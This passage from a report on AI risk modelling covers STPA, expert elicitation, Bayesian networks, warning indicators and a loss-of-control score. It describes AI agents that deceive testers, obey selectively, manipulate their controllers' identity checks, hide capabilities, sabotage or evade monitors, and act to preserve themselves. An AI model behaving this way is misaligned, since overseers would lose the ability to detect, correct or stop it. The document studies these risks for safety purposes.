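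A high value means that the company might not notice harm in time, but it doesn't mean that harm is coming. Carlucci and colleagues propose similar measures, including the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions.

### Causes of lost control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, tried to prepare STPA's fourth step in advance for AI by compiling general causes that analysts can use as prompts when they study a particular system. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) Their framework has six life-cycle stages: design, development, deployment, operations, system update and decommissioning. They detailed only operations and some decisions about deployment, and only for a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI.

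They went round the control loop one part at a time and described 16 scenarios in which people could lose control.

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for choosing commands | 5 | Staff know that they should take an AI offline, but the business depends on it. |
| The controller's process model | 6 | An AI behaves well in tests and pursues other goals when detection is unlikely. |
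| The supervised process | 4 | An AI obeys only the commands that don't interfere with its own goals. |
| The channels for commands and feedback | 1 | An AI manipulates the identity check so that the real controller appears to be an impostor. |

A longer table in an appendix links each cause to a command, a type of unsafe action and a characteristic of the AI, such as deception. An analyst responsible for one system can use it to trace an unsafe action back to its causes, while a regulator can start from a characteristic of AI and see what it might lead to. The table needs more work, however. Some rows give "human error" as the characteristic of AI, and every row has the same placeholder for the hazard, so users have to supply the hazards themselves.

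Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags planned bombings. Staff check samples of the flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, the agent can predict which chats they will sample, so it follows orders only for those. In another, staff order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. This would overwhelm the people who read the flags, so the agent doesn't obey. Staff notice and force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat.

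Disobedience is dangerous in the first scenario and helpful in the second, but in both, staff might see only a chat that the agent should have flagged and didn't. The framework prompts an analyst to consider both explanations but gives no test for telling them apart. Staff would need further feedback, such as the number of flags waiting to be read or reports of threats from other sources. The invented agency's system already includes such reports.

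Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many of its general causes fitted the example. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the framework and the example. They did not compare the framework with alternatives, and they leave several arrangements for later work, including groups of AI agents, AI that modifies its own training, and controllers that are partly or wholly AI. The omission of AI controllers matters for the company if its monitor is a copy of the agent. The focus on operations also leaves out the trainers, although several scenarios begin with goals that an AI acquired in training. They say it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than people.

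In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) concludes from a different worked example that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He adds that other systematic methods might also find them.

### Effort and the system's boundary

The analysis grows quickly with the number of controllers and commands. STPA checks each command for four types of unsafe action, so a company with ten controllers that each give five commands has 200 possible unsafe actions to consider, and each may have several causes. Carlucci and colleagues limited their model to three controllers to keep it manageable. They used a language model to propose causes and a separate instance to group them, and they warn that this may have skewed which causes they considered.

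Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its services suggests that a small analysis can be worthwhile. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made that judgement in hindsight, and the study did not concern AI. An analyst can also save effort by concentrating on the worst losses, since every unsafe command traces back to the losses it could cause. Koessler and Schuett point out that there is no standardised way to use STPA, so part of the initial effort goes into deciding how to do it.

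Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction conceived by the analyst, and recommend including the parts over which its designers have some control. This is practical advice for an engineer, but it can exclude what matters most when two organisations depend on each other. If the company draws the boundary around itself, the analysis leaves out the supplier's ability to shut down its own server. Including the supplier makes "take the server offline" a command, so the analyst has to ask who gives it and how that person would learn of the intrusion. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email waited in a mailbox at this kind of boundary between organisations.

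Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis around the developer and left harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis. They accept that other analysts would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources, but reply that STPA makes such judgements open to inspection. This is an advantage over informal discussion, though readers can inspect only what the analyst included. Analysts can guard against omissions with little effort by listing every message that crosses the boundary and asking the organisation on the other side what it does with each.

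### When the agent influences its supervisors

The standard diagram shows commands going down and information coming up, but an agent can use information to influence the people above it. Koessler and Schuett imagine a researcher who, after many conversations with a model, becomes falsely convinced that it is conscious and secretly gives it internet access. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI may form its own model of its controller, and they cite "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people meant to control it.

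Supervising a more capable party is not hopeless in principle. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a chief executive directing thousands of people who together are far more intelligent. They concede that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it can deceive, which weakens the comparison considerably. An executive can usually rely on some employees to report what others conceal, but copies of one model may all conceal the same thing.

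An analyst can represent this influence by treating the agent as a controller of the operator. At the company, the agent's requests, explanations and reports all affect what the operator decides, so each needs checking against a source the agent can't alter. The operator could compare the agent's report of a night's work with the access logs of the servers it used. If the agent can also edit those logs, they aren't reliable feedback, however recent they are. For the night on the supplier's server, the best record is probably the supplier's log, which the company can see only if it has arranged access beforehand.

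## Putting probabilities on the diagrams

Control-structure analysis finds unsafe commands without estimating how likely they are, and the probabilities in the company's fault tree were only illustrative. A company that wanted real estimates would have few past cases to count, so it would have to ask experts, combine their answers, and allow for steps that tend to happen together.

### From a diagram to an estimate

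*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into parts that can be estimated, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each part would change at different levels of capability, and combine the answers. A scenario's risk is the product of how often it starts, the probability that it then runs to the end, and the resulting harm.

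Deciding how finely to divide a scenario takes judgement. Murray and colleagues split a step until an expert can estimate its probability, and stop when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than estimating the step directly. For example, if the company already knows how often its monitor misses a staged intrusion, it gains little by listing every reason for a miss.

Experts give a best guess and a range for each part. The table shows illustrative answers for the company with the AI agent. The best guesses are close to the figures in its fault tree.

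| Part of the estimate | Lowest plausible | Best guess | Highest plausible | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.475 |
| Chance that an attempt leads to more than a day of activity | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| Damage if it does | $50,000 | $200,000 | $4 million | $808,000 |

The last column gives each range's mean, using a common formula for lopsided ranges, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6, which treats the two ends as absolute limits. Multiplying the three means gives an expected loss of about $20,500 a year, nearly 13 times the $1,600 from multiplying the three best guesses, because each range extends much further above the best guess than below it.

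Analysts usually combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each row, favouring values near the best guess, and multiplies them together. Repeating this thousands of times gives both an average and a spread of results. The company should report both because, with ranges like these, a few runs with very high costs pull the average above most of the results.

The spread reflects how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. On the mean figures, the company would lose about $800,000 roughly once every 40 years, so no single year would look like the average. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total when rare, extreme losses account for much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

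### The Delphi technique

The Delphi technique is a common way to collect such estimates from a group, which can range from a handful of experts to a hundred or more. Organisers send everyone the same questions, and the experts answer separately and give their reasons. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers. Koessler and Schuett report that the process usually takes two to four rounds and ends when the group agrees or opinions stop changing.

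Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague or abandon a view, but it doesn't remove the temptation to move towards the majority. Agreement in the last round may therefore reflect conformity as well as better information.

The evidence for the technique is encouraging but narrow. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that for estimates of known quantities and short-term forecasts, the technique was usually more accurate than the average of individual judgements or an unstructured group discussion. Its accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail the experts exchange between rounds, and on their knowledge and forecasting skill.

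Koessler and Schuett know of only one long-term test. A panel predicted whether each of 18 scenarios for the mental health profession in the United States would occur, and over the next 30 years 14 of the predictions proved correct. For those 14, the panel's timing was right to within about one to five years. Coin tosses would get at least 14 right less than 2% of the time, if the outcomes were unrelated. However, the organisers had suggested the scenarios, and if most of them were likely developments, answering "yes" to everything might have scored nearly as well. The panel could also draw on the history of an established profession, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

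Koessler and Schuett nevertheless recommend the technique, though they say companies should not take the results at face value. They suggest using it before a release, as they do with cross-impact analysis, to estimate how competitors would respond. OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4, and the forecasters predicted that a delay would reduce competitive pressure.

Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and estimate again. The organisers combine the second answers without requiring agreement. Each expert also gives a percentage confidence that the truth lies within their stated range. Otherwise, one expert might intend a "plausible" range to cover half the possibilities and another nearly all of them.

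### Steps that happen together

Dung and Mai's ten safeguards showed how much can depend on whether failures are independent, and the same is true of only two steps. If experts give each step a probability of 0.1, the probability of both is 0.01 if the steps are independent and 0.1 if they always occur together. In general,

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first),

so if the second step has a 0.3 chance once the first has happened, the answer is 0.03.

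The simplest solution is to ask for that conditional probability directly. The analyst can also give a shared cause its own place in the diagram, as with the shared list of approved addresses in the company's fault tree. Both solutions take more work as the model grows. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

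Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at one stage of a cyberattack is likely to be good at other stages too. But if analysts add a new input for every link between existing inputs, the new ones may be so uncertain that the estimate gets no better. This is a good reason to use fewer inputs and think hard about the links between them.

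An expert's answers can also depend on one another. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.1 and another gives each 0.5. The probability that both steps happen is then 0.01 by the first expert's figures and 0.25 by the second's, which average 0.13. If the analyst averages each step first, each becomes 0.3 and the probability of both is only 0.09, because this mixes one expert's optimism with the other's pessimism. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in a simulation run from the same expert.

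### A small Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a causal diagram in which each item has a probability that depends on the items pointing to it. When analysts learn something about one item, they can use the network to update the probabilities throughout the diagram.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent can find and exploit undiscovered software weaknesses. It has a test for this capability, and it worries about serious damage to an outside system within a year. The network has two arrows from the capability, one to the test result and one to the harm. The inputs are again illustrative.

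| Item | If the capability is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Test is positive | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Harm occurs | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Before the test, the probability of harm is

P(harm) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074.

Now imagine 1,000 agents like this one. About 300 have the capability, and 270 of those test positive. Of the 700 without it, 140 test positive as well. So 270 of the 410 positive results are correct, and the probabilities after a positive test are

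P(capability | positive) = 0.27/0.41 = 0.66

P(harm | positive) = 0.66 × 0.2 + 0.34 × 0.02 = 0.139.

A positive test therefore almost doubles the probability of harm. A negative test lowers the probability of the capability to 0.05 and the probability of harm to 0.029.

A second positive test would raise the probability of the capability to 0.90 if the two tests' errors were independent. If the second test used the same tasks and always produced the same errors as the first, the probability would stay at 0.66 no matter how many times the company ran it.

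The agent might also hide a capability, or the testers might not try hard enough to bring it out. Murray and colleagues expect the uncertainty from both problems to be a massive common cause of underestimation, since it affects every estimate that relies on the tests. Suppose these problems reduced the test's chance of detecting the capability from 0.9 to 0.5. After a negative result, the probability that the agent has the capability would be 0.21 instead of 0.05, and the probability of harm would be 0.058, twice the earlier figure.

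The company can also find out which input most needs further work. If experts put the initial probability of the capability between 0.1 and 0.5, the probability of harm after a positive test would range from 0.08 to 0.17. If they put the probability of harm from a capable agent between 0.05 and 0.5, the probability of harm after a positive test would range from 0.04 to 0.34. The second range is much wider, and even a perfect capability test would not narrow it, so the company would do better to study what a capable agent could reach and how quickly staff could stop it.

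### An estimate for ransomware

The group that developed the six-step method also applied it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine risk models and had human experts estimate the effect of AI in one of them. This model concerns ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until the victim pays. In it, attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of skill target small and medium-sized businesses.

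The expected yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, each one's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The baseline figures assume that AI gives attackers negligible help. They come from sources such as security companies, law enforcement and press reports, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, although the test involved only one person.

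AI capability enters the model through two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. For each part of the model, experts considered an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty, and estimated what attackers could achieve with it. The model has ten parts and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates as ranges, with reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

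The simulation compares the baseline with two levels of AI: the best performance on the benchmarks by October 2025, and a system that can reliably do all the tasks. The first is now a year old, so the second may be closer to what attackers could use today. The experts' estimates imply that AI increases the total risk at both levels, and by more at the higher one. They also imply a long tail of very costly outcomes. More than three-quarters of the simulated results are below the average.

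The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also differed in how closely the width of their ranges matched their distance from the group, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, although an expert far from everyone else might be expected to give a wide range. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of difficulty.

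For the other eight models, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. For example, halving each of four factors makes their product one-sixteenth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

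In seven of the nine models, AI at the 2025 level increased the risk. In the other two it reduced the risk. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Narrowing a range could also lower the company's estimate. If somebody lowered the highest plausible damage from $4 million to $1 million, the expected loss would fall by about 60% even though no best guess had changed. A reader who saw only the final figure might conclude that the danger had diminished.

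Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. The study achieved this for the ransomware model, where the disagreement is mostly about quantities. Disagreements in the other eight models are harder to learn from because one language model produced all the estimates of AI's effect. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems is somewhat circular.

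### Scenario estimates and risk thresholds

In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compared this scenario-based method with a proposal to use Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include people who developed each proposal, so it is well informed but not an independent assessment.

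The threshold proposal comes from Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They reviewed the thresholds at which AI companies say a model's cyber capabilities would become dangerous. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which two evaluators could easily interpret differently. The company Magic was more specific and included a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs, but even that measures capability rather than risk.

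Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that reflect risk, and they use a network to combine test results, information about attackers, and the state of defences. They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers send people deceptive messages, but do not propose a single definitive threshold.

The company's small network shows how this could work. Suppose managers let the agent run overnight only if the yearly probability of serious harm is below 0.10. Before the test, the probability is 0.074, so the agent may run. After a positive test, it is 0.139, so the agent must stop. If engineers then add a control that halves a capable agent's chance of causing harm, from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.073 and the agent may run again. The new control would not change whether the agent had crossed a threshold based only on capability, so managers using such a threshold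 would need another way to judge whether the control was sufficient.

The proposals differ less than their names suggest, because Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks. Their networks run from capability through the steps of an attack to the damage, and omit some of the links needed to reason in other directions. For example, analysts cannot use such a network to calculate how success at one step should change their estimate of another. Jackson and colleagues aim for a broader network that includes defenders' actions. The scenario-based method is better for finding the step of an attack where a defence would help most, while the broader network is better for deciding whether the overall risk has become too high.

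Experts can take up to a month of part-time work to estimate a single detailed scenario, and nine scenarios still leave out most possible attacks. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound may be enough to compare defences, but a low total cannot show that a system is safe.

A Bayesian network needs more probabilities as it gains arrows. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of those causes, and an item with eight such causes needs 256. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a feedback loop. The company could include the current pressure on reviewers as an item, but to show how growing reliance on the agent increases that pressure, it would need a separate copy of the relevant items for each month.

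### Coarser estimates and maps of disagreement

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a less precise approach. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the assessor works through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its setting allows it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. Both competence and incompetence can create hazards. The company's agent might be skilled enough to break into a server, or it might accidentally corrupt records during a repair it had permission to make. The assessor traces paths forward from the system and backward from possible harms, recording assumptions along the way.

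Murray and colleagues report the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused).

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the company's agent has the capability, a 0.4 chance that somebody would misuse it, and a 0.5 chance that misuse would cause harm. Multiplying these gives a 0.06 chance of harm. The company's Bayesian network gave 0.074 because it also allowed for harm without the capability. The formula covers a single path, so the assessor has to estimate any others separately. For an agent that acts on its own, the assessor would also have to replace "misused" with something like "acts without authorisation".

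Wisakanto and colleagues place the results in bands that span orders of magnitude. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar compromise in the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Bands show that an estimate is rough, but they can exaggerate small differences near a boundary. If one band ended at 0.1, the company's 0.074 and 0.139 would fall into different bands, while 0.011 and 0.09 would share one. An assessor can avoid misleading readers by noting when an estimate is close to a boundary. Murray and colleagues are concerned that such a systematic search may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

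In the 2022 summary report of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, Clarke, Cottier and colleagues mapped the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and showed how they depend on one another. These include whether AI progress could be discontinuous and whether training could produce a system that pursues its own objectives. People can enter their own probabilities in the project's software. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and 50% could use such a map to find out whether they disagree about one early hypothesis or many later ones. They would still need to agree that the map contains the right hypotheses and arrows.

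### Numbers on a disputed diagram

Estimates help a company set priorities, since a list of 20 weaknesses doesn't show which to fix first. They also allow comparison with other dangers. Murray and colleagues cite aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also easier to correct than vague ones. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, analysts know to review it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

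However, detailed numbers can give a false sense of accuracy. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the results could depend heavily on weak assumptions. The problem is worst when people disagree about the diagram itself. In Barrett and Baum's model, for example, the same illustrative inputs give a probability of safety failing of about 6% or 94%, depending on how the uncertain gate is read. Giving the two readings equal weight produces exactly 50%, which neither reading supports.

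Many workshop participants favoured building several models with different structures and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on which measure helps most may matter more than agreement on the total risk. But the models need to be reasonably independent. If they all rely on the same benchmark or the same experts, they may agree because they share a mistake.

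Suppose the company's staff disagree about whether the agent can get out through either an open network route or a wrongly given approval, or needs both. Using the earlier fault-tree figures, including the mistake on the shared address list, the yearly chance of more than a day of unauthorised activity is 0.0120 if either is enough and 0.0043 if the agent needs both. If either is enough, eliminating the mistake would lower that chance by 0.0038, while halving the monitor's failures would lower it by 0.0026. If the agent needs both, the reductions would be 0.0040 and 0.0001. Fixing the list is the better choice in both cases, so the company can go ahead without settling the disagreement. But if it had promised to keep the yearly chance below 0.01, it would have to find out which diagram was right, because it would be keeping that promise only if the agent needs both.

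## From a diagram to a warning indicator

A company that promises to keep the yearly chance of a long intrusion below 0.01 has to notice when that chance rises. Staff can't observe the chance directly, so they have to pick something on the diagrams that they can observe and decide in advance what to do when it changes. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed their canaries without the tests and thresholds that this requires.

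### From an item to a measure

An item on a diagram becomes a warning indicator when somebody gives it a measure, a threshold, a person who watches it and an agreed response. To measure "Reviewers approve by habit", an item on the company's causal map, the head of review could plant 20 requests a week that any careful reviewer would refuse, and count the approvals. The threshold might be two approvals in a week, and the response might be to cut the limit on open requests from 20 to 10.

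The table does the same for four other items. The numbers for the company are illustrative throughout.

| Item | Measure | Threshold | Who watches | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts an unauthorised action | Blocked connections per 1,000 tasks | 5 | Monitoring team | Agent stops running overnight until somebody has read the logs |
| Credentials last a year | Credentials over 30 days old that open an outside server | 1 | Security team | Revoke them the same day |
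| Monitor misses the activity | Share of staged intrusions missed | 25% | Platform team | Agent loses its outside connections |
| Contact list is out of date | Share of suppliers that answer a test call within an hour | Below 90% | Head of security | Agent stops work for any supplier that didn't answer |

The agent's attempts belong to every minimal cut set in the fault tree, so they are a reasonable place to start. But if the number of blocked connections falls from four to zero, the agent may have stopped trying, it may have found a route that nobody blocks, or the records may have stopped arriving, as they did when the monitor kept reading the old log server. Staff therefore need to read the first row of the table together with the staged intrusions in the third row.

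### Indicators of risk and indicators of control

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, call these two kinds of measure key risk indicators and key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the controls work, such as the number of times a month that users get round a model's restrictions. In the company's table, the first row measures risk and the other three measure controls. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models.

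They link risk indicators and control indicators through a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, a control indicator must reach a threshold of its own. In their fictional example, a model scores 60% on Cybench, the set of security puzzles used in the ransomware estimate. The developer must then protect the model against theft to a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

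Once a developer has fixed any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold, the third follows. The company's fault tree shows how this works. Let *a* be the yearly chance that the agent attempts an unauthorised action, *q* the chance that prevention and detection then both fail, and *T* the tolerance. The company keeps its promise if

a × q ≤ T, or q ≤ T/a.

With *T* at 0.01, this gives the following requirements.

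| Yearly chance of an attempt | Highest acceptable chance that both layers fail | Staged attempts in a row that the layers must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 0.050 | 59 |
| 0.40 | 0.025 | 119 |

The company is in the middle row. Its two layers fail together with probability 0.060 because of the mistake on the shared address list, so it is already breaking its promise. Correcting the list would lower this probability to 0.041, which is low enough for the current agent but not for a new model twice as likely to make an attempt. Managers can work this out before they buy the new model.

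The last column shows how many tests in a row the layers must pass to support the promise. With fewer, layers no better than the limit would have more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. The tests also have to vary, because sending 59 staged attempts to the same address on the same afternoon would mostly test one entry on one list. Staff who knew about the exercise would also answer alerts faster than usual.

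Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capabilities and risks remain hard to establish. They add that developers have few controls for the most severe risks, so in practice the main thing they can vary is how capable a model becomes. They say a developer that can't reach the required control threshold must pause development until it can. They also make a senior manager, the risk owner, accountable for each risk, and have a different executive run the risk process and challenge the owner's decisions. At the company, the manager who wants repairs finished quickly would then not be the only judge of whether an alarm matters.

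### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the company is in real danger in 5% of quarters. An alarm sounds in 80% of the dangerous quarters and, falsely, in 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 quarters, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those set off the alarm. Of the 950 safe quarters, 95 set it off too. The alarm is therefore right 40 times out of 135:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.30.

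An alarm that catches four in five dangers is still wrong 70% of the times it goes off, because safe quarters are much more common than dangerous ones. A second alarm with the same error rates can help a great deal or not at all.

| When staff act | Dangerous quarters caught | Safe quarters with a false alarm | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm sounds | 80% | 10% | 30% |
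| Two independent alarms both sound | 64% | 1% | 77% |
| Either of two independent alarms sounds | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Two alarms that always agree both sound | 80% | 10% | 30% |

Two alarms based on the same log will tend to go off together, so the second adds little, like a capability test repeated on the same tasks. An alarm based on the company's firewall log and another based on the supplier's records might be nearly independent.

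Waiting for both independent alarms means missing more than a third of the dangerous quarters, so matching the response to the evidence makes sense. Suppose a danger costs $200,000 if nobody acts, and acting prevents the whole loss. After one alarm, the expected saving is about $59,000, which easily justifies paying two engineers to read logs for a day, but not suspending the agent for the quarter at a cost of $100,000. After both alarms, the expected saving is $154,000, so the suspension is worthwhile.

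Repeated false alarms may also lead people to stop checking, a harm that this sum leaves out. In the fault tree, staff ignore 10% of alerts. If false alarms raised that to 40%, an alarm that sounds in 80% of dangerous quarters would lead to action in 48% of them instead of 72%.

The company can't learn these rates by waiting, because it has a dangerous quarter only about once in five years and would need about 50 years to see ten. It can estimate them within weeks by staging dangers, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to stage.

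### How early a warning has to come

An alarm can be right and still come too late. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and becomes dangerous at some threshold. A model at a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away, so a warning there gives eight months. If the necessary control takes twelve months to build, the warning has to come three doublings ahead, at an eighth of the threshold. In general, a warning at a fraction *f* of the threshold, with a doubling time *d*, gives a lead time of

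L = d × log₂(1/f).

Testing uses up some of this time. If staff test every three months and take a month to analyse the results, a model could pass the warning level just after one test and go unreported for four months. Those four months are a whole doubling, so the warning level has to drop to a sixteenth. Campos and colleagues recommend testing at fixed time intervals as well as after set increases in training computation, because better tools and prompts can make a model more capable after training ends.

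A mistake about the growth rate matters just as much. If the capability doubles every three months rather than four, a warning at an eighth of the threshold gives nine months instead of twelve, and the company goes three months without its control after the capability reaches the threshold. Growth may also be uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that thresholds include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A margin covers moderate surprises, but if a capability went from almost nothing to dangerous between two tests, a warning set at any fraction of the threshold would come too late.

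Earlier warnings are also less reliable, since a model at a sixteenth of a threshold may never reach it. The sensible response is modest preparation, such as ordering equipment and drafting procedures, leaving the more burdensome restrictions until later. Campos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. They want developers to use the regular relationship between computing power and performance to forecast which thresholds a planned model will cross and, before the final training run begins, to start work on controls that take a long time to put in place. By the time a finished model fails a test, its developer is usually under pressure to meet a release date.

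### A combined score for loss of control

Each of these indicators tracks one item. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined many signals into a single score for the risk that an AI system comes to operate durably outside human control. They assume this requires a motive at odds with what people intend, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring, all at once. An AND gate would join these three conditions in a fault tree.

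They divided the three factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measured the aspects with 29 tasks. A model's score for each factor is the average of its aspects, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the product of the three:

Score = motive × capability × evasion.

A model with values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would have an overall score of 0.096. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had overall scores from 0.06 to 0.17.

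To test whether the score predicts behaviour, the researchers built 20 scenarios with 20 variants each. In each scenario, an agent in a contained computing environment can do something harmful. In one, the agent is short of memory and can shut down a competing program to get more. A case counts as a failure if the agent takes the harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, doesn't catch it.

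Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Huang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each scenario from the aspects involved in it, and the correlation across all pairs of model and scenario was lower, at 0.57. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 70% of the variation between models but only a third of the variation between pairs. The score is better at identifying which models to worry about than at predicting in which scenarios a given model will fail. With only 13 models, even the 0.84 is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a range from 0.54 to 0.95, and it treats the models as unrelated although five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

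Nobody has tested the score against real events. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that real loss of control could not be observed safely. The study also uses "predict" in a limited sense, because it compares short tests with longer simulations of the same models and so doesn't estimate how long before a failure the score would rise. Some agreement between the two was likely from the start, because each simulated scenario combines aspects that the short tests measure.

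A few of the components are also questionable. In one published example, the agent's instructions tell it to save a malicious program in a hidden folder before deleting the original. An agent that does so is obeying a harmful instruction, which is a problem, but a different one from pursuing its own goal. Curiosity counts towards a dangerous motive, and one of its two tests measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. At the company, an agent that asked before acting would be safer, and managers who rewarded a lower score might train it to stop asking.

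The separate factors are probably more useful than the total. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion. A threshold based on capability alone would have treated the two models alike. The factors also suggested what to fix. For Qwen3.5-27B, extra training on its three weakest aspects of motive reduced the failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. Telling the monitor to expect deception and persuasion, the model's strongest forms of evasion, reduced the failure rate from 32% to 30%. Doing both reduced it to 22%.

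### How indicators stop working

A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it. In the same study, models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, which the researchers measured by asking them to identify their stage of development and to find monitoring programs among other files. They scored much lower on concealing their abilities (0.18) and sabotaging the monitor (0.21), so most of the models could detect monitoring when asked to, but few did much in response.

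This may not last, and a combined score could hide the change. For example, a model might score 0.4 on motive, 0.6 on capability and 0.3 on evasion, for a combined score of 0.072. Its successor is better at evasion, scoring 0.4, but it also recognises tests well enough to give harmless answers to the questions about motive, which lowers that score to 0.2. The combined score falls by a third, to 0.048, even though the model has become more dangerous. Huang and colleagues looked for concealment by comparing a model's answers when the prompt said it was under evaluation with its answers when the prompt said it was not. This method works only if the model believes the prompt.

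AI systems can also become too capable for a test to measure. METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete reached its reliable limit of about 16 hours in May 2026. Suppose a company considered a model dangerous once it could complete 128-hour tasks, and set a warning at an eighth of that level, or 16 hours. The warning would arrive just as the measure stopped being reliable, and for the next twelve months nobody could tell whether the model was at 20 hours or 100. METR could add longer tasks, but a 128-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working weeks, so timing people on enough of them is slow and expensive. A company that depends on such a measure should track how close the best models are to its limit, and start commissioning harder tasks well before they reach it.

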